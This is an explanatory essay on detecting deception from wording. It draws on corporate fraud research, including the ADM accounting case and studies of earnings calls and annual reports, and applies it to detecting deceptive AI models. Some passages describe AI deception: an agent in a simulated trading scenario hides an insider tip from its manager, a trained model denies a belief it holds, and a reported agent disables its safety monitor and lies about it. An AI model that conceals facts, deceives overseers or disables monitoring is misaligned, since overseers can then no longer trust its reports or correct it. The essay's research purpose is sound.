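# Detecting deception in text: what corporate fraud research implies for catching deceptive AI models

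## What counts as a lie, and how a lie detector is scored

Deception detection from text means trying to tell from a speaker's words alone whether the speaker is lying. Psychologists have spent decades looking for cues, which are measurable features of wording, such as the rate of first-person pronouns, that might differ between lies and honest statements. Since about 2010, accounting researchers have tried the same approach on company executives, whose remarks to investors survive as transcripts and whose financial accounts sometimes turn out to be false. More recently, AI researchers have begun to ask whether anything similar works on language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Researchers can also measure the numbers a model computes while it writes, which they can't do with an executive, but they disagree about whether they need to.

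### Lies, errors and misleading truths

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not it is. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes an example from Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner who believes a comrade is hiding elsewhere tells his Fascist interrogators that the comrade is in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. The prisoner lied even though his statement was true. An honest error, which is a false statement that the speaker believes, is not a lie.

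The traditional philosophical definition also requires that the speaker wants the listener to believe the statement, which excludes actors and novelists. AI researchers often drop this condition because it is already hard to establish what a model believes, let alone what it intends. Suppose engineers train a model to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise, as *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned the words as a reflex.

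People can also mislead without lying. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call a misleading true statement like this a palter. Silence can mislead too, and under the traditional definition it is not a lie either.

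Strategic deception means misleading someone because doing so serves a goal. It includes palters (true statements meant to mislead) and deliberate silences, but not errors or reflexes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain the boundary with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. One test is whether it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, the simpler explanation looks more likely. The same kind of test, changing what the listener knows and seeing whether the behaviour changes, works on AI models.

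### An executive and a trading agent

Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), an American agricultural company, told investors for several years that its Nutrition division would increase its operating profit by 15 to 20 percent a year. For 2021 it reported 20 percent. Its finance chief, Ray Young, presented the division's results on earnings calls, the quarterly calls on which executives discuss results and answer analysts' questions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, later found that another division had given Nutrition a $20.7 million rebate that the original sales contracts did not provide for (*In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young*, 2026). According to the SEC's order, growth would have been 17 percent without the rebate. In 2024 ADM issued a restatement, a correction of accounts it had already published,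 to fix the divisions' past figures.

The SEC found that Young was negligent in approving the rebate and in failing to mention it on the calls. (Young settled without admitting or denying the findings.) Negligence does not establish that he lied, because a speaker who fails to check a claim may still believe it. Young's successor, Vikram Luthar, told investors in January 2023 that Nutrition had "continued its strong growth trajectory in 2022". In a separate court case, the SEC (2026) alleges that Luthar had directed improper adjustments to make the division appear to meet its targets. Both men gave investors similar good news, but if the allegations are right, they differed in what they knew.

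Luthar's sentence is also hard to call false. According to the SEC, Nutrition would still have grown 5 percent in 2022 without the adjustments, compared with the reported 7 percent. The complaint about both men's remarks is largely about what they left out.

Accounting researchers usually cannot tell what an executive knew, so they have to assume it. In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) marked a call as deceptive if the company later restated that quarter's accounts and the restatement showed signs of a serious problem. One version of their criteria required an Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release (AAER), the SEC's notice of an accounting enforcement action; the ADM order is an AAER. Larcker and Zakolyukina explicitly assume that chief executives and finance chiefs know when someone has manipulated the accounts. Going by the SEC's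 findings, that assumption would be false for Young's calls.

The best-known AI example dates from 2023, when Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the role of a stock trader called Alpha at an invented firm. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how the model, under pressure to perform, received a colleague's tip about a merger that was not yet public. It traded on the tip, against company policy, and then hid the tip when it reported to its manager. Its instructions did not tell it to lie. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the scenario is still used as a test. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), a grader counts a report as honest if it mentions non-public information and as deceptive if it does not. A report can therefore be graded as deceptive for leaving that information out, even if it contains no false statement.

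Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can be sure the agent's deception was strategic, since the model may have treated the scenario as a request to play a dishonest character. Shkolnikov reran a version of the scenario on two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. When the manager did not know, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. That is some evidence that the models' answers depended on whether the manager could still be misled. But the effect shrank to 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen when the question was worded negatively. Spelling out the tactic of concealment in the instructions also raised concealment far more than supplying a motive alone did, by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The scenario therefore shows that models can behave deceptively,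 but it is much weaker evidence about where the deception comes from.

Such behaviour has now also occurred outside simulations. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on one of its models had removed a safety monitor during a routine task and then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### What a detector can read

A lie detector for a language model can use three kinds of evidence. The first is the model's answer, which the user sees. The second is the chain of thought, reasoning that many current models write out before the answer and that users may never see. The third is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes.

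These can disagree. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to act on a hidden belief that its user was a woman and to deny having any such belief. Asked to translate a sentence into French, it used feminine word endings. Asked directly what it believed, it reasoned "I do know the user is female" and then answered, "I don't have any information about your gender". Someone who saw only the second answer would have little to go on, while someone who saw the reasoning would hardly need a detector. (The researchers built the model so that its reasoning would give it away, and a chain of thought does not always record what drove an answer.)

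The choice of detector depends on the evidence available. A text judge is a second language model that reads the tested model's answer, its chain of thought or both, and rates whether the text is deceptive. A probe is a small classifier trained on the tested model's activations. Other detectors need more access to the model than a text judge but less than a probe. They use the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" in response to follow-up questions. These probabilities carry more information than the word the model writes.

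An outside analyst on an earnings call hears only the equivalent of a model's answer. The closest thing to a chain of thought at ADM was its internal messages. In March 2021, with the Nutrition rebate nearly settled, the division's president wrote to Luthar that he did not like the word "rebate" because it sounded like a gift. Luthar replied that he was calling it "risk sharing". The SEC could quote that exchange years later because it had access to the company's records, which investors on the call did not. Nobody can record the equivalent of activations from a finance chief.

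### Scoring a detector

In this invented example, a detector examines 1,000 statements, 20 of which are lies. It flags the statements it rates as suspicious and passes the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lies | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest statements | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all statements that are lies, here 20 of 1,000, or 2 percent. The true positive rate is the share of lies that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that it flags, here 98 of 980, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are lies, here 16 of 114, or about 14 percent. Roughly six in seven flagged statements are therefore honest.

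Plain accuracy, the share of all statements that the detector gets right, does not show this. The detector classifies 898 statements correctly, or 89.8 percent. A detector that labeled every statement honest would get 980 right, or 98 percent, and never catch a lie. When lies are rare, accuracy mostly measures how the detector treats honest statements.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving lies and honest statements equal weight. It is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest statements passed. For the detector in the table, that is the average of 80 and 90 percent, or 85 percent. The detector that passes everything scores 50 percent, the average of 0 and 100, which is the same as guessing by coin flip would score on average.

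Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a statement is flagged as a lie. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest statements. The AUC (some papers write AUROC) measures performance without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and scoring every lie above every honest statement gives 1.

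The table is enough to work one out, if the detector gives only two scores, high for flagged statements and low for passed ones. Pairing every lie with every honest statement makes 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs. The lie scores higher in 16 × 882 = 14,112 of them. In another 5,096 pairs the two statements tie, either because the detector flagged both or because it passed both. Counting those as half gives:

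(14,112 + 2,548) / 19,600 = 0.85

When a detector gives only two scores, its AUC always equals its balanced accuracy. A detector with finer scores could do better or worse, depending on how it ranked the statements within each group.

AUC and balanced accuracy do not depend on the base rate, so they are convenient for comparing detectors across experiments. For the same reason, a detector can score high on either measure and still have poor precision, as in the table.

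These numbers mean little if the detector was trained on the same statements used to score it. Suppose that most of the deceptive calls in a collection happen to come from telephone companies. A program trained to separate deceptive calls from honest ones may rely on the word "subscribers". It will then score well on those calls but be useless to an analyst studying a bank. Researchers therefore fit a detector on one set of statements and test it on another, as Larcker and Zakolyukina did. This guards against memorising individual examples, but not against quirks that run through a whole collection, since the test statements may share them. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, found that several kinds of detector that did well on established collections of deceptive writing fell to near chance on new collections, in which people argued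 for claims that they did or did not believe.

### Two views

One view is that researchers should look for deception in the text AI models write. A model that deceives over a long task has to plan, and today's models do much of their planning in words, which are easy to examine and which a person can check. The opposing view is that researchers must measure internal states, because a sufficiently capable deceiver will write exactly what an honest model would write. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that researchers often make this second argument, and that many of the difficulties in testing a deception detector apply whichever kind of evidence it uses.

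The two views disagree on four questions, all of which fraud researchers have had to face with only words as evidence. Does a detector built on one kind of lie catch other kinds? How does anyone know which of the statements used to build and test it were lies? When lies are rare, how many of the detector's alarms are false? And what happens once speakers, or models through training, learn what the detector looks for?

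## The case for text from executives' earnings calls

Earnings calls look like a promising place to detect lies from wording. Executives have a lot to lose, they talk at length about the numbers they may have misstated, and analysts press them for answers. The transcripts are public, so a detector that worked on them could cover almost any listed company. Larcker and Zakolyukina built a detector from word counts alone, and their results are probably still the best evidence that an executive's wording can reveal a lie.

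### Why lying might change a speaker's words

The study's cues for deception come from psychology, mainly from a review by Aldert Vrij that describes four accounts of how lying affects speech. On the emotional account, liars feel guilty and fear getting caught, so they sound negative and give short, evasive statements. On the cognitive effort account, inventing a story is hard work, so an unprepared liar gives little detail, falls back on generalities and hesitates. On the attempted control account, liars know that listeners may be suspicious and choose their words to avoid incriminating themselves. On the lack of conviction account, liars sound tentative because they feel uncomfortable with their claims or never experienced what they describe.

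All four accounts predict that liars will say "I" and "me" less, because they want distance from their words. The accounts' other predictions conflict, mostly because control can undo the effects of emotion and effort. Suppose an analyst asks a finance chief why profit margins rose, and the true reason is a false bookkeeping entry. A finance chief who did not expect the question might give a short, vague answer full of "um", while one who had prepared might give a long, smooth and specific one. So a long answer without hesitation could be evidence for or against a lie, depending on how well the speaker had prepared.

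Larcker and Zakolyukina accepted this. For 8 of their 19 cues, including length and hesitation, they predicted no direction. Leaving the direction open was honest, and they called the work exploratory, but a result in either direction on those cues would have fitted some theory.

### From transcripts to a score

They started with 29,663 transcripts of calls held between September 2003 and May 2007. For each call, they gathered everything the chief executive (CEO) said into one text and everything the chief financial officer (CFO) said into another. Dropping texts shorter than 150 words left them with 17,150 CEO texts and 16,032 CFO texts. The median CEO text had 2,902 words and the median CFO text 1,910.

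A program then measured 19 features of each text. One was its length, and the other 18 were counts of words or phrases in a category, adjusted for length. Most of the categories came from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a dictionary that psychologists use to sort words into groups such as anxiety ("worried", "nervous") and negation ("no", "never"). Larcker and Zakolyukina wrote three more lists after reading ten transcripts from quarters that companies later restated. One covers appeals to general knowledge, such as "you know" and "everybody knows", and the other two cover mentions of shareholder value and of creating value.

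Counting words ignores their order and context. "Not great" counts as one negation and one extreme positive word. "Challenging" and "tremendous" are on both the extreme positive and extreme negative lists. "Strong" counts as extreme positive emotion, although executives use it to describe almost anything. Luthar's remark about ADM's "strong growth trajectory" would have added one to that count.

To turn the counts into a score, they used logistic regression, which gives each cue a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

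probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₉x₁₉))

Here each x is a cue and each b is its weight. A positive weight means that more of the cue makes deception more likely. The program picks the weights that best fit the texts that are already labeled.

To test the model, the researchers randomly divided the texts into ten parts, each with the same share of deceptive texts. They fitted the model on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been the test set once. They then repeated the whole procedure for nine more random divisions and averaged the 100 results.

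### How well the words did

Larcker and Zakolyukina tried four versions of the label "deceptive", from the loosest to the strictest.

| Label | What had to accompany the restatement | Share of CEO texts | CEO AUC | CFO AUC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nontrivial | A serious weakness in financial controls, a late filing, a change of auditor or a special notice to the SEC | 13.6% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Irregularity or accounting issue | An irregularity, or errors in revenue or core expenses | 9.5% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
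| Irregularity | A company statement mentioning fraud or irregularity, an official or independent investigation, or a class action | 7.9% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AAER | An SEC enforcement release alleging fraud or material misstatement | 1.6% | 0.63 | 0.67 |

All eight results beat guessing by more than chance would easily explain. Even the best, 0.67, is far too weak to justify accusing anyone, especially when few calls are deceptive. But the model had no information about the company's finances or what the executive was claiming.

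The model's improvement from the top of the table to the bottom also supports the case. Loose labels include many honest mistakes, so a model that detects deception should do better as those drop out. Larcker and Zakolyukina found something similar when they sorted executives by how much their personal wealth depended on the share price. The AUC was 2 to 6 points higher (on a scale of 100) for CEOs whose wealth depended on it more, and the improvement for CFOs was smaller. Executives with more to gain from a false report are more likely to have known about it, so this is some evidence that the model responded to intent.

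Larcker and Zakolyukina also compared their text models with five models that used accounting figures, which is a harder test than comparing them with guessing. These figures included unusual accruals (roughly, profit that a company has booked but not yet received in cash). The text models matched or beat the accounting models in almost every comparison. On the irregularity label, for example, the CEO text model scored 0.59 and a standard accruals model 0.55. The exception was a model that Dechow and colleagues had designed specifically to predict AAERs. It scored 0.73 on that label, against 0.66 for the CFO text model. Larcker and Zakolyukina called this perhaps the fairest comparison.

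They also checked whether the scores would have been useful to investors by tracking, from February 2004 to August 2007, hypothetical portfolios of the companies with the highest deception scores, holding each company's shares for three months. Portfolios based on CFOs' words returned less than the shares' exposure to four common market factors would predict. In ten of the twelve versions, the shortfall was statistically significant and ranged from 4 to 11 percent a year. Portfolios based on CEOs' words showed no significant effect.

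No investor could have followed the strategy, because fitting the model required knowing about restatements that companies had not yet announced. The effect also vanished when larger companies counted for more in the portfolio, which suggests that it came from small firms. The strategy earned some of its weakest returns with the AAER label, on which the text models were most accurate. Larcker and Zakolyukina suspect that AAERs are too rare for such a coarse strategy to pick out.

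### Which words gave executives away

Appeals to general knowledge were among the most consistent cues. For CEOs and the AAER label, Larcker and Zakolyukina report an odds ratio of 1.98. This means that if a CEO used 29 more such phrases in a text of median length, with everything else unchanged, the odds of deception would be 1.98 times as high. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. On average, a CEO text has a 1.6 percent chance of carrying the AAER label, so the odds are 1.6 to 98.4, or about 0.016. Multiplying by 1.98 gives 0.032, which corresponds to a chance of 3.1 percent.

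An ordinary CEO would not add 29 of these phrases, though. The median was three per text, and three-quarters of the texts had about seven or fewer. Each extra phrase raises the odds by only about 2.4 percent. Moving from the lower quartile (one phrase) to the upper quartile (seven) raises them by about 15 percent, which takes the chance from 1.6 to 1.8 percent. Extreme positive words matter more. Moving from the lower quartile (14 words) to the upper (26) raises the odds by about 70 percent, and the chance from 1.6 to 2.7 percent. To the extent that the model works, it does so by combining many weak signals, none of which is enough to identify deception on its own.

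The next table compares the main cues with Larcker and Zakolyukina's predictions. A difference counts if it was statistically significant for at least one of the four labels.

| Cue | Prediction for deceptive texts | CEOs | CFOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "mine" | Fewer | No clear difference | Fewer, on the loosest label only |
| Appeals to general knowledge | Either | More | More |
| Extreme positive words | Either | More | No clear difference |
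| Anxiety words | More | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Negations | More | No clear difference | More |
| Certainty words | Fewer | No clear difference | More |
| Tentative words | More | No clear difference | More |
| Length | Either | No clear difference | Longer |

Fewer self-references, in the first row, was the only prediction that all four accounts shared, and it held in just one of the eight models. CEOs whose companies later restated used fewer anxiety words like "worried", the reverse of what the emotional account predicts, and more words like "fantastic". Larcker and Zakolyukina read this as attempted control, with CEOs deliberately keeping bad feeling out of their speech. They thought the emotional account fitted CFOs best, because CFOs used more negations and, on the AAER label, more swearing and extreme negative words. But CFOs also used more words of certainty and spoke for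 longer, which fits the control account better.

The cues to deception differ between CEOs and CFOs. Larcker and Zakolyukina checked whether accounting training explained the difference by looking at the 12 percent of CEO texts whose speaker had an accounting background. Those CEOs did not sound like CFOs. A detector that used one set of cues for everyone would therefore lose some accuracy, even among executives at the same companies.

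Models using only the prepared remarks that usually open a call did about as well as models using only the answers to questions. This is surprising, because one would expect lies to show more in unscripted answers, where the speaker has to think. Larcker and Zakolyukina suggest that executives deliver even a script in their own manner. That may be right, but it fits poorly with the cognitive effort explanation, since someone reading a script is not struggling to invent a story. Another possibility is that the models were simply recognising particular executives or companies.

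### The lie or the speaker?

False accounts often cover several quarters in a row. CBS News, reporting on an earlier version of the study, said that about seven in ten companies with one deceptive call had others. A random split of the calls will usually put some of an executive's deceptive calls in the training data and others in the test data. If a CEO constantly says "you know", whether or not the accounts are accurate, and the company later restates two years of accounts, the model may learn to treat "you know" as a sign of deception. It may then score well on the test data only because the same CEO appears there. This risk is greatest for the AAER label, because only 274 CEO texts had it and they presumably came from many fewer CEOs.

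Larcker and Zakolyukina tested for this problem by comparing each executive's word counts with that person's own average over earlier, non-deceptive quarters. A CEO who always says "you know" would no longer stand out. The models still did better than chance, by 6 to 14 AUC points for CEOs and 6 to 12 for CFOs. The largest drop in AUC, from 0.64 to 0.56, was for CEOs on the loosest label.

The cues changed more than the accuracy did. Appeals to general knowledge stopped predicting deception, which suggests that they had reflected the type of speaker. CEOs now referred to themselves less when deceptive, as the theories predict. On the irregularity label, 29 more self-references than usual went with 59% lower odds of deception. Extra negations became a sign of deception in CEOs, and extreme positive words remained one. For CFOs, the cues became much weaker. These results are arguably the study's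 best evidence that lying itself changes wording, because they come from comparing executives with themselves.

The adjustment does not settle the matter, because it removes an executive's usual style but not whatever was unusual about a bad year. Two calls from the same crisis could still share wording, with one in the training set and the other in the test set. Larcker and Zakolyukina report no test that kept all of an executive's calls in the same set. Their portfolio exercise fitted the model only on earlier quarters, but the same companies could appear again in later ones. They conclude only that their results are unlikely to be "entirely spurious".

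Comparing the same people's lies and truthful statements also rules out differences between speakers. Burgoon, Mayew and colleagues (2015), in *Which Spoken Language Markers Identify Deception in High-Stakes Settings?*, analysed more than 1,000 statements from the calls of a single company that had restated its accounts, and marked whether each one concerned the misreported matters. The speakers were the company's CEO and CFO on six quarterly calls, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Spot a Liar, Listen Closely*. Statements related to the fraud contained more hedging and more positive words. They were also longer and more detailed, although the researchers had expected liars to keep things short and simple.

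This agrees with the longer texts and tentative words that Larcker and Zakolyukina found among CFOs. But the study covers only two people, and it has its own confounder, because statements about the misreported accounts differ from the rest in subject as well as honesty. An honest executive might also hedge more and give more detail when talking about revenue than when thanking the staff.

### Keeping companies apart

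Recent work has dealt with repeated speakers by putting all of a company's calls in either the training data or the test data. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, collected 109 calls held within a year before a company announced that investors should no longer rely on its past accounts. They matched each call with two from the same quarter, usually in the same industry, at companies with no such announcement. Their main model weighted words by how often they appeared in a call and how rare they were in other calls. Its AUC was 0.63, within the range Larcker and Zakolyukina reported. So a text model can beat chance on companies that were not in its training data.

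However, the text of the calls added little to public information. Efe and colleagues built a second model from public facts such as the company's size, age, losses, late filings and changes of auditor. It scored 0.65 without the text, and adding the text did not change its score. A useful gain remains possible because the sample is small. The 95 percent interval for the improvement runs from −0.05 to 0.11. When they trained on restatements filed by 2019 and tested on later ones, text scored 0.57 and public facts scored 0.59.

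The signal also did not look much like lying. It came largely from companies connected with special-purpose acquisition companies, shells that raise money on the stock market to buy a private business. Many of these companies restated their accounts in 2021, around the time of an SEC staff statement on how to account for warrants, a kind of option to buy shares. The model was best at ranking restatements about how to classify warrants or equity (AUC 0.82), which a company can need without anyone having lied. Without the shell-company cases, the model's AUC fell to 0.56, no longer clearly better than chance. Calls from two to three years before the announcement also scored about as high as the last call before it (0.57 and 0.58 among companies with both), which suggests that the model had learned which kinds of companies restate.

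This does not quite refute the case for text. Most restatements correct errors rather than fraud, and Efe and colleagues did not try to separate out the fraudulent ones or test the older word lists. Larcker and Zakolyukina, by contrast, did best on the label closest to fraud. But the newer study does show that a text model can reach an AUC of 0.63 without detecting deception, so a similar figure elsewhere is weak evidence that a model has detected it.

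A modern language model might do better because it can follow an argument rather than just count words. Efe and colleagues masked the names of companies and people in whole transcripts, then asked a model with 27 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) whether a restatement would follow. The model's AUC was 0.67. Combining its answers with the public facts raised the AUC by 0.07 over the public facts alone, a gain that chance would not easily explain.

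However, the masking had not worked. When asked which company was speaking, the model gave the exact stock symbol for 66 percent of the transcripts. Given only the company's name and the date, it predicted restatements with an AUC of 0.65, almost as well as it did from the full call. The model also came out in 2026, after all of the restatements, so its training data may have included some of them. Random folds cause a similar problem for word-count models by putting the same executive in both the training and test data, but a language model's training data may cover every company in the test.

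### Voices and human listeners

A transcript leaves out how an executive sounds. In *Analyzing Speech to Detect Financial Misreporting*, Hobson, Mayew and Venkatachalam (2012) tested commercial software sold as a way to find signs of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of saying one thing and believing another. They first tried it on laboratory volunteers, some of whom misreported, and found that its readings tracked signs of dissonance. They then applied it to CEOs on earnings calls. According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2012), published under the same title, the research covered 59 students in the laboratory and 1,572 calls, and accuracy was 11 percent better than chance.

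That is about as good as models that use accounting figures alone. The link between voice and restatements also held after the researchers controlled for cues from wording, so the voice seems to carry information that the transcript does not. It is unclear what that information is, because the software is proprietary, and Hobson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how it works or rule out that it responds to some emotion other than dissonance.

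A more recent paper, *Lie to me* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), found a much larger gap between voice and text in 1,039 calls from 548 companies. No company appeared in both the training and test data. A language model read up to eight exchanges per call and answered 45 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the manager had given a number or dodged the question. A classifier using those answers reached an AUC of only 0.55, while one using the audio reached 0.90 in the main run and averaged 0.85 over three runs.

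The study is less relevant to lying than its title suggests. Chen and Zhang mainly predicted whether a company would file a report late within the next two years, which can happen for many honest reasons. The length of the call alone gave an AUC of 0.71, well above the score for the text. The audio score fell to chance when they swapped recordings between calls, so the classifier depended on the particular recording. But it could have been using sound quality or the speaker's identity rather than how evasive the manager sounded. The poor result for text is still informative, because the checklist included direct questions about evasion and the answers barely helped to predict trouble.

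People are not clearly better than the software. Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, recruited 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience. Each judged excerpts from four calls, drawn from a pool of five companies with fraud-related restatements and five without. The auditors knew that half of the ten companies were fraudulent. Left to their own judgment, they were right about the fraudulent companies no more than half the time, though they did better on the honest ones. The researchers had expected this, because an auditor who wrongly suspects a client immediately faces extra work and an angry client, and so learns to explain warning signs away.

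Other auditors received a short instruction saying that deceivers often feel dissonance, which shows as negative emotion. Their accuracy on the fraudulent companies rose above 50 percent, and they were better at identifying the sentences about the fraud. This supports the idea that executives' answers contain usable clues that even experts miss unless someone tells them what to look for. The result is surprising because Larcker and Zakolyukina found that deceptive CEOs used fewer anxiety words, though a CEO can sound uneasy while using very positive language. The test also favoured the instruction, because all ten excerpts came from the calls in the 2012 voice study, and the researchers already knew that signs of dissonance in those calls were associated with misreporting.

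## The case for text from annual reports

Every company listed on a US stock exchange files an annual report with the SEC on Form 10-K. Besides the accounts, it contains the management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), in which managers explain why revenue, costs and profits changed. The MD&A averaged about 10,000 words in the reports collected for *Decoding the numbers and language behind financial statement fraud* (Oliveira, 2024).

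A company's executives, accountants and lawyers must all agree on the text of an MD&A, and much of it repeats the previous year's. Brown, Crowley and Elliott (2020), in *What Are You Saying?*, note that managers and lawyers produce these filings jointly, which leaves parts of them vague and formulaic. Psychological accounts of lying are therefore much less useful here than for earnings calls, which record individual people talking. Legal review removes hesitations, and a shortage of "I" means little in a document that calls its author "the Company". But filing is compulsory, so researchers can study companies that would have preferred to say nothing. If false accounts leave a trace in these reports, it may be in the choice of topics rather than the style.

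### Word lists and readability

The oldest methods count words from fixed lists or measure how hard the text is to read. General-purpose lists work badly on financial prose because they treat words such as "liability" as negative, so two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, wrote lists specifically for company filings. The usual measure of readability is the Fog index:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

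The result is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs to understand the text. The idea is that managers with something to hide will write less clearly. But "company" and "operations" both count as difficult words, even though investors understand them easily.

Brown and colleagues compared the readability of misreported filings with that of others, and the result depended on which of three labels they used for misreporting. Filings that led to an AAER had almost the same average Fog score as the rest (17.7 against 17.8). Filings that companies later restated because of apparent irregularities were slightly easier to read than the rest (18.0 against 18.3), while filings that companies later amended for similar reasons were harder to read (18.4 against 17.9). The word lists did no better on AAERs, with negative words making up 1.29 percent of the misreported filings and 1.26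 percent of the others.

Combining 20 such measures of style still gave an AUC of 0.65 on AAERs, close to what Larcker and Zakolyukina got from earnings calls. However, one of the measures was the amount of formatting code in the electronic file. AAER filings had much less of it than other filings, and the amended filings had much more. Formatting code grew over the years, while AAER cases were concentrated in the early 2000s, so this measure may partly reflect when a company filed its report.

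### Letting a program choose the words

Purda and Skillicorn used a program to find the words whose frequencies best separated fraudulent reports from honest ones, rather than starting with a theory of how liars write. They kept the top 200 words and trained a classifier on them. *Deep Learning application for fraud detection in financial statements* (Craja, Kim and Lessmann, 2020) reports that their sample had 1,407 fraudulent reports and 4,708 others (23 percent fraudulent), and that the classifier's AUC was 0.89. *Sniffing out fraud word by word*, an article from the Smith School of Business at Purda's university, adds that the method caught 80 percent of frauds and that some of the words it relied on were fairly innocuous.

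An AUC of 0.89 is far above what text models achieved on earnings calls. But a program that can use any word can also use words that identify a company, an industry or a period, which is much harder with a fixed list of emotion words.

The more persuasive result compares reports from the same company. Purda and Skillicorn included quarterly reports, so they could follow each company from its last honest report to its first fraudulent one. The classifier's "probability of truth" fell sharply between the two. The company, its industry and presumably much of the standard wording were the same in both reports, so a fixed habit of writing can't explain the fall. A change in the business could. Managers often start falsifying accounts because something has gone wrong, and an honest report about the same bad quarter would also use new words.

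### Topic models

A topic model measures what a document is about. The version that fraud researchers use, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each report as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities attached:

expected share of a word in a report = sum over topics of (topic's share of the report × word's share of the topic)

Suppose that "acquisition" makes up 4 percent of the words in a mergers topic and 0.1 percent of those in a pensions topic. In a report that is 20 percent mergers and 80 percent pensions, it should make up 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.88 percent of the words. The algorithm starts with only the word counts and searches for the topics, and the mixture of them in each report, that would make those counts likely. People don't specify the topics in advance, but name them afterwards by looking at their most typical phrases.

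Brown and colleagues ran the algorithm on 131,528 annual reports filed from 1994 to 2012. They used it to find 31 topics in each five-year window, then measured how much of each report in the following year was about each topic, compared with other companies in the same industry. To check that the topics were meaningful, they showed 180 online workers three words from one topic and one from another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The workers were right 40 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing, which is only weak evidence that the topics were clearly defined.

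They then fitted a logistic regression on each five-year window and tested it on the next year's reports. This is closer to real use than a random split because the model never trains on later reports. The table compares topics with style measures and with 17 financial variables, such as accruals, company size and recent share returns.

| | AAERs | Irregularities in restatements | Irregularities in amended reports |
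|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misreported filings | 505 of 37,806 | 527 of 32,098 | 697 of 42,314 |
| Share misreported | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Years tested | 1999–2010 | 2005–2012 | 1999–2012 |
| AUC, style | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| AUC, topics | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| AUC, financial variables | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, financial variables and style | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| AUC, all three | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

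Topics alone did about as well as the financial variables, and adding topics to the other two sets helped on two of the three labels. The text therefore contained information missing from the numbers. In an article for Singapore Management University, Crowley told Alvin Lee that the reason for ignoring the numbers was that managers who misreport figures will do it "in a believable fashion".

The study's best-known result, a 59 percent improvement, is for the 5 percent of reports with the highest scores each year. Adding topics raised the average share of a year's AAER filings that fell in this group from 14.1 to 22.4 percent. These are averages of yearly percentages, so a year with few frauds counts as much as a year with many. Across all years, the number of misreported filings caught rose from 70 to 96 out of 419, an increase of 37 percent.

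Even that gain depends on companies that had already misreported in the training window. When Brown and colleagues removed those companies' filings from the test set, 134 of the 419 cases remained. Topics alone put 7 of them in the top 5 percent, about as many as random selection would, and 21 in the top 10 percent, where chance would give about 13. Adding topics to the financial and style variables lowered the number caught in the top 5 percent from 26 to 24. Adding them to the financial variables alone raised it from 23 to 26, which the paper reports as a 71 percent gain, again by averaging yearly rates, although some years had only two or three cases left. With so few frauds, none of these differences is reliable, but they offer little support for the 59 percent.

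The jewellery chain Zale shows how a company's earlier reports could help the model. The SEC found that Zale had accounted improperly for television advertising costs between 2004 and 2009. The full model ranked Zale's reports in roughly the top 3 percent in every year except 2004, the first year of the misreporting and so the only one for which the training data held no earlier Zale report labeled as false. Brown and colleagues write that no case of misreporting fell in both the training and the test data, but Zale looks like a counterexample. They did not have the dates of the SEC's releases, so they trained the model as if all the AAER cases in the window were already known.

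### Neural networks and language models

All the methods so far ignore word order. Craja and colleagues used a neural network that takes it into account. The network converts each word into 300 numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. It then processes each sentence forwards and backwards, so that the representation of "strong" depends on the words around it. It represents the sentence as a weighted sum of its word representations. It does the same with sentences to represent the document, and a final layer uses the result to calculate a probability of fraud. An auditor can start with the sentences that were given the most weight.

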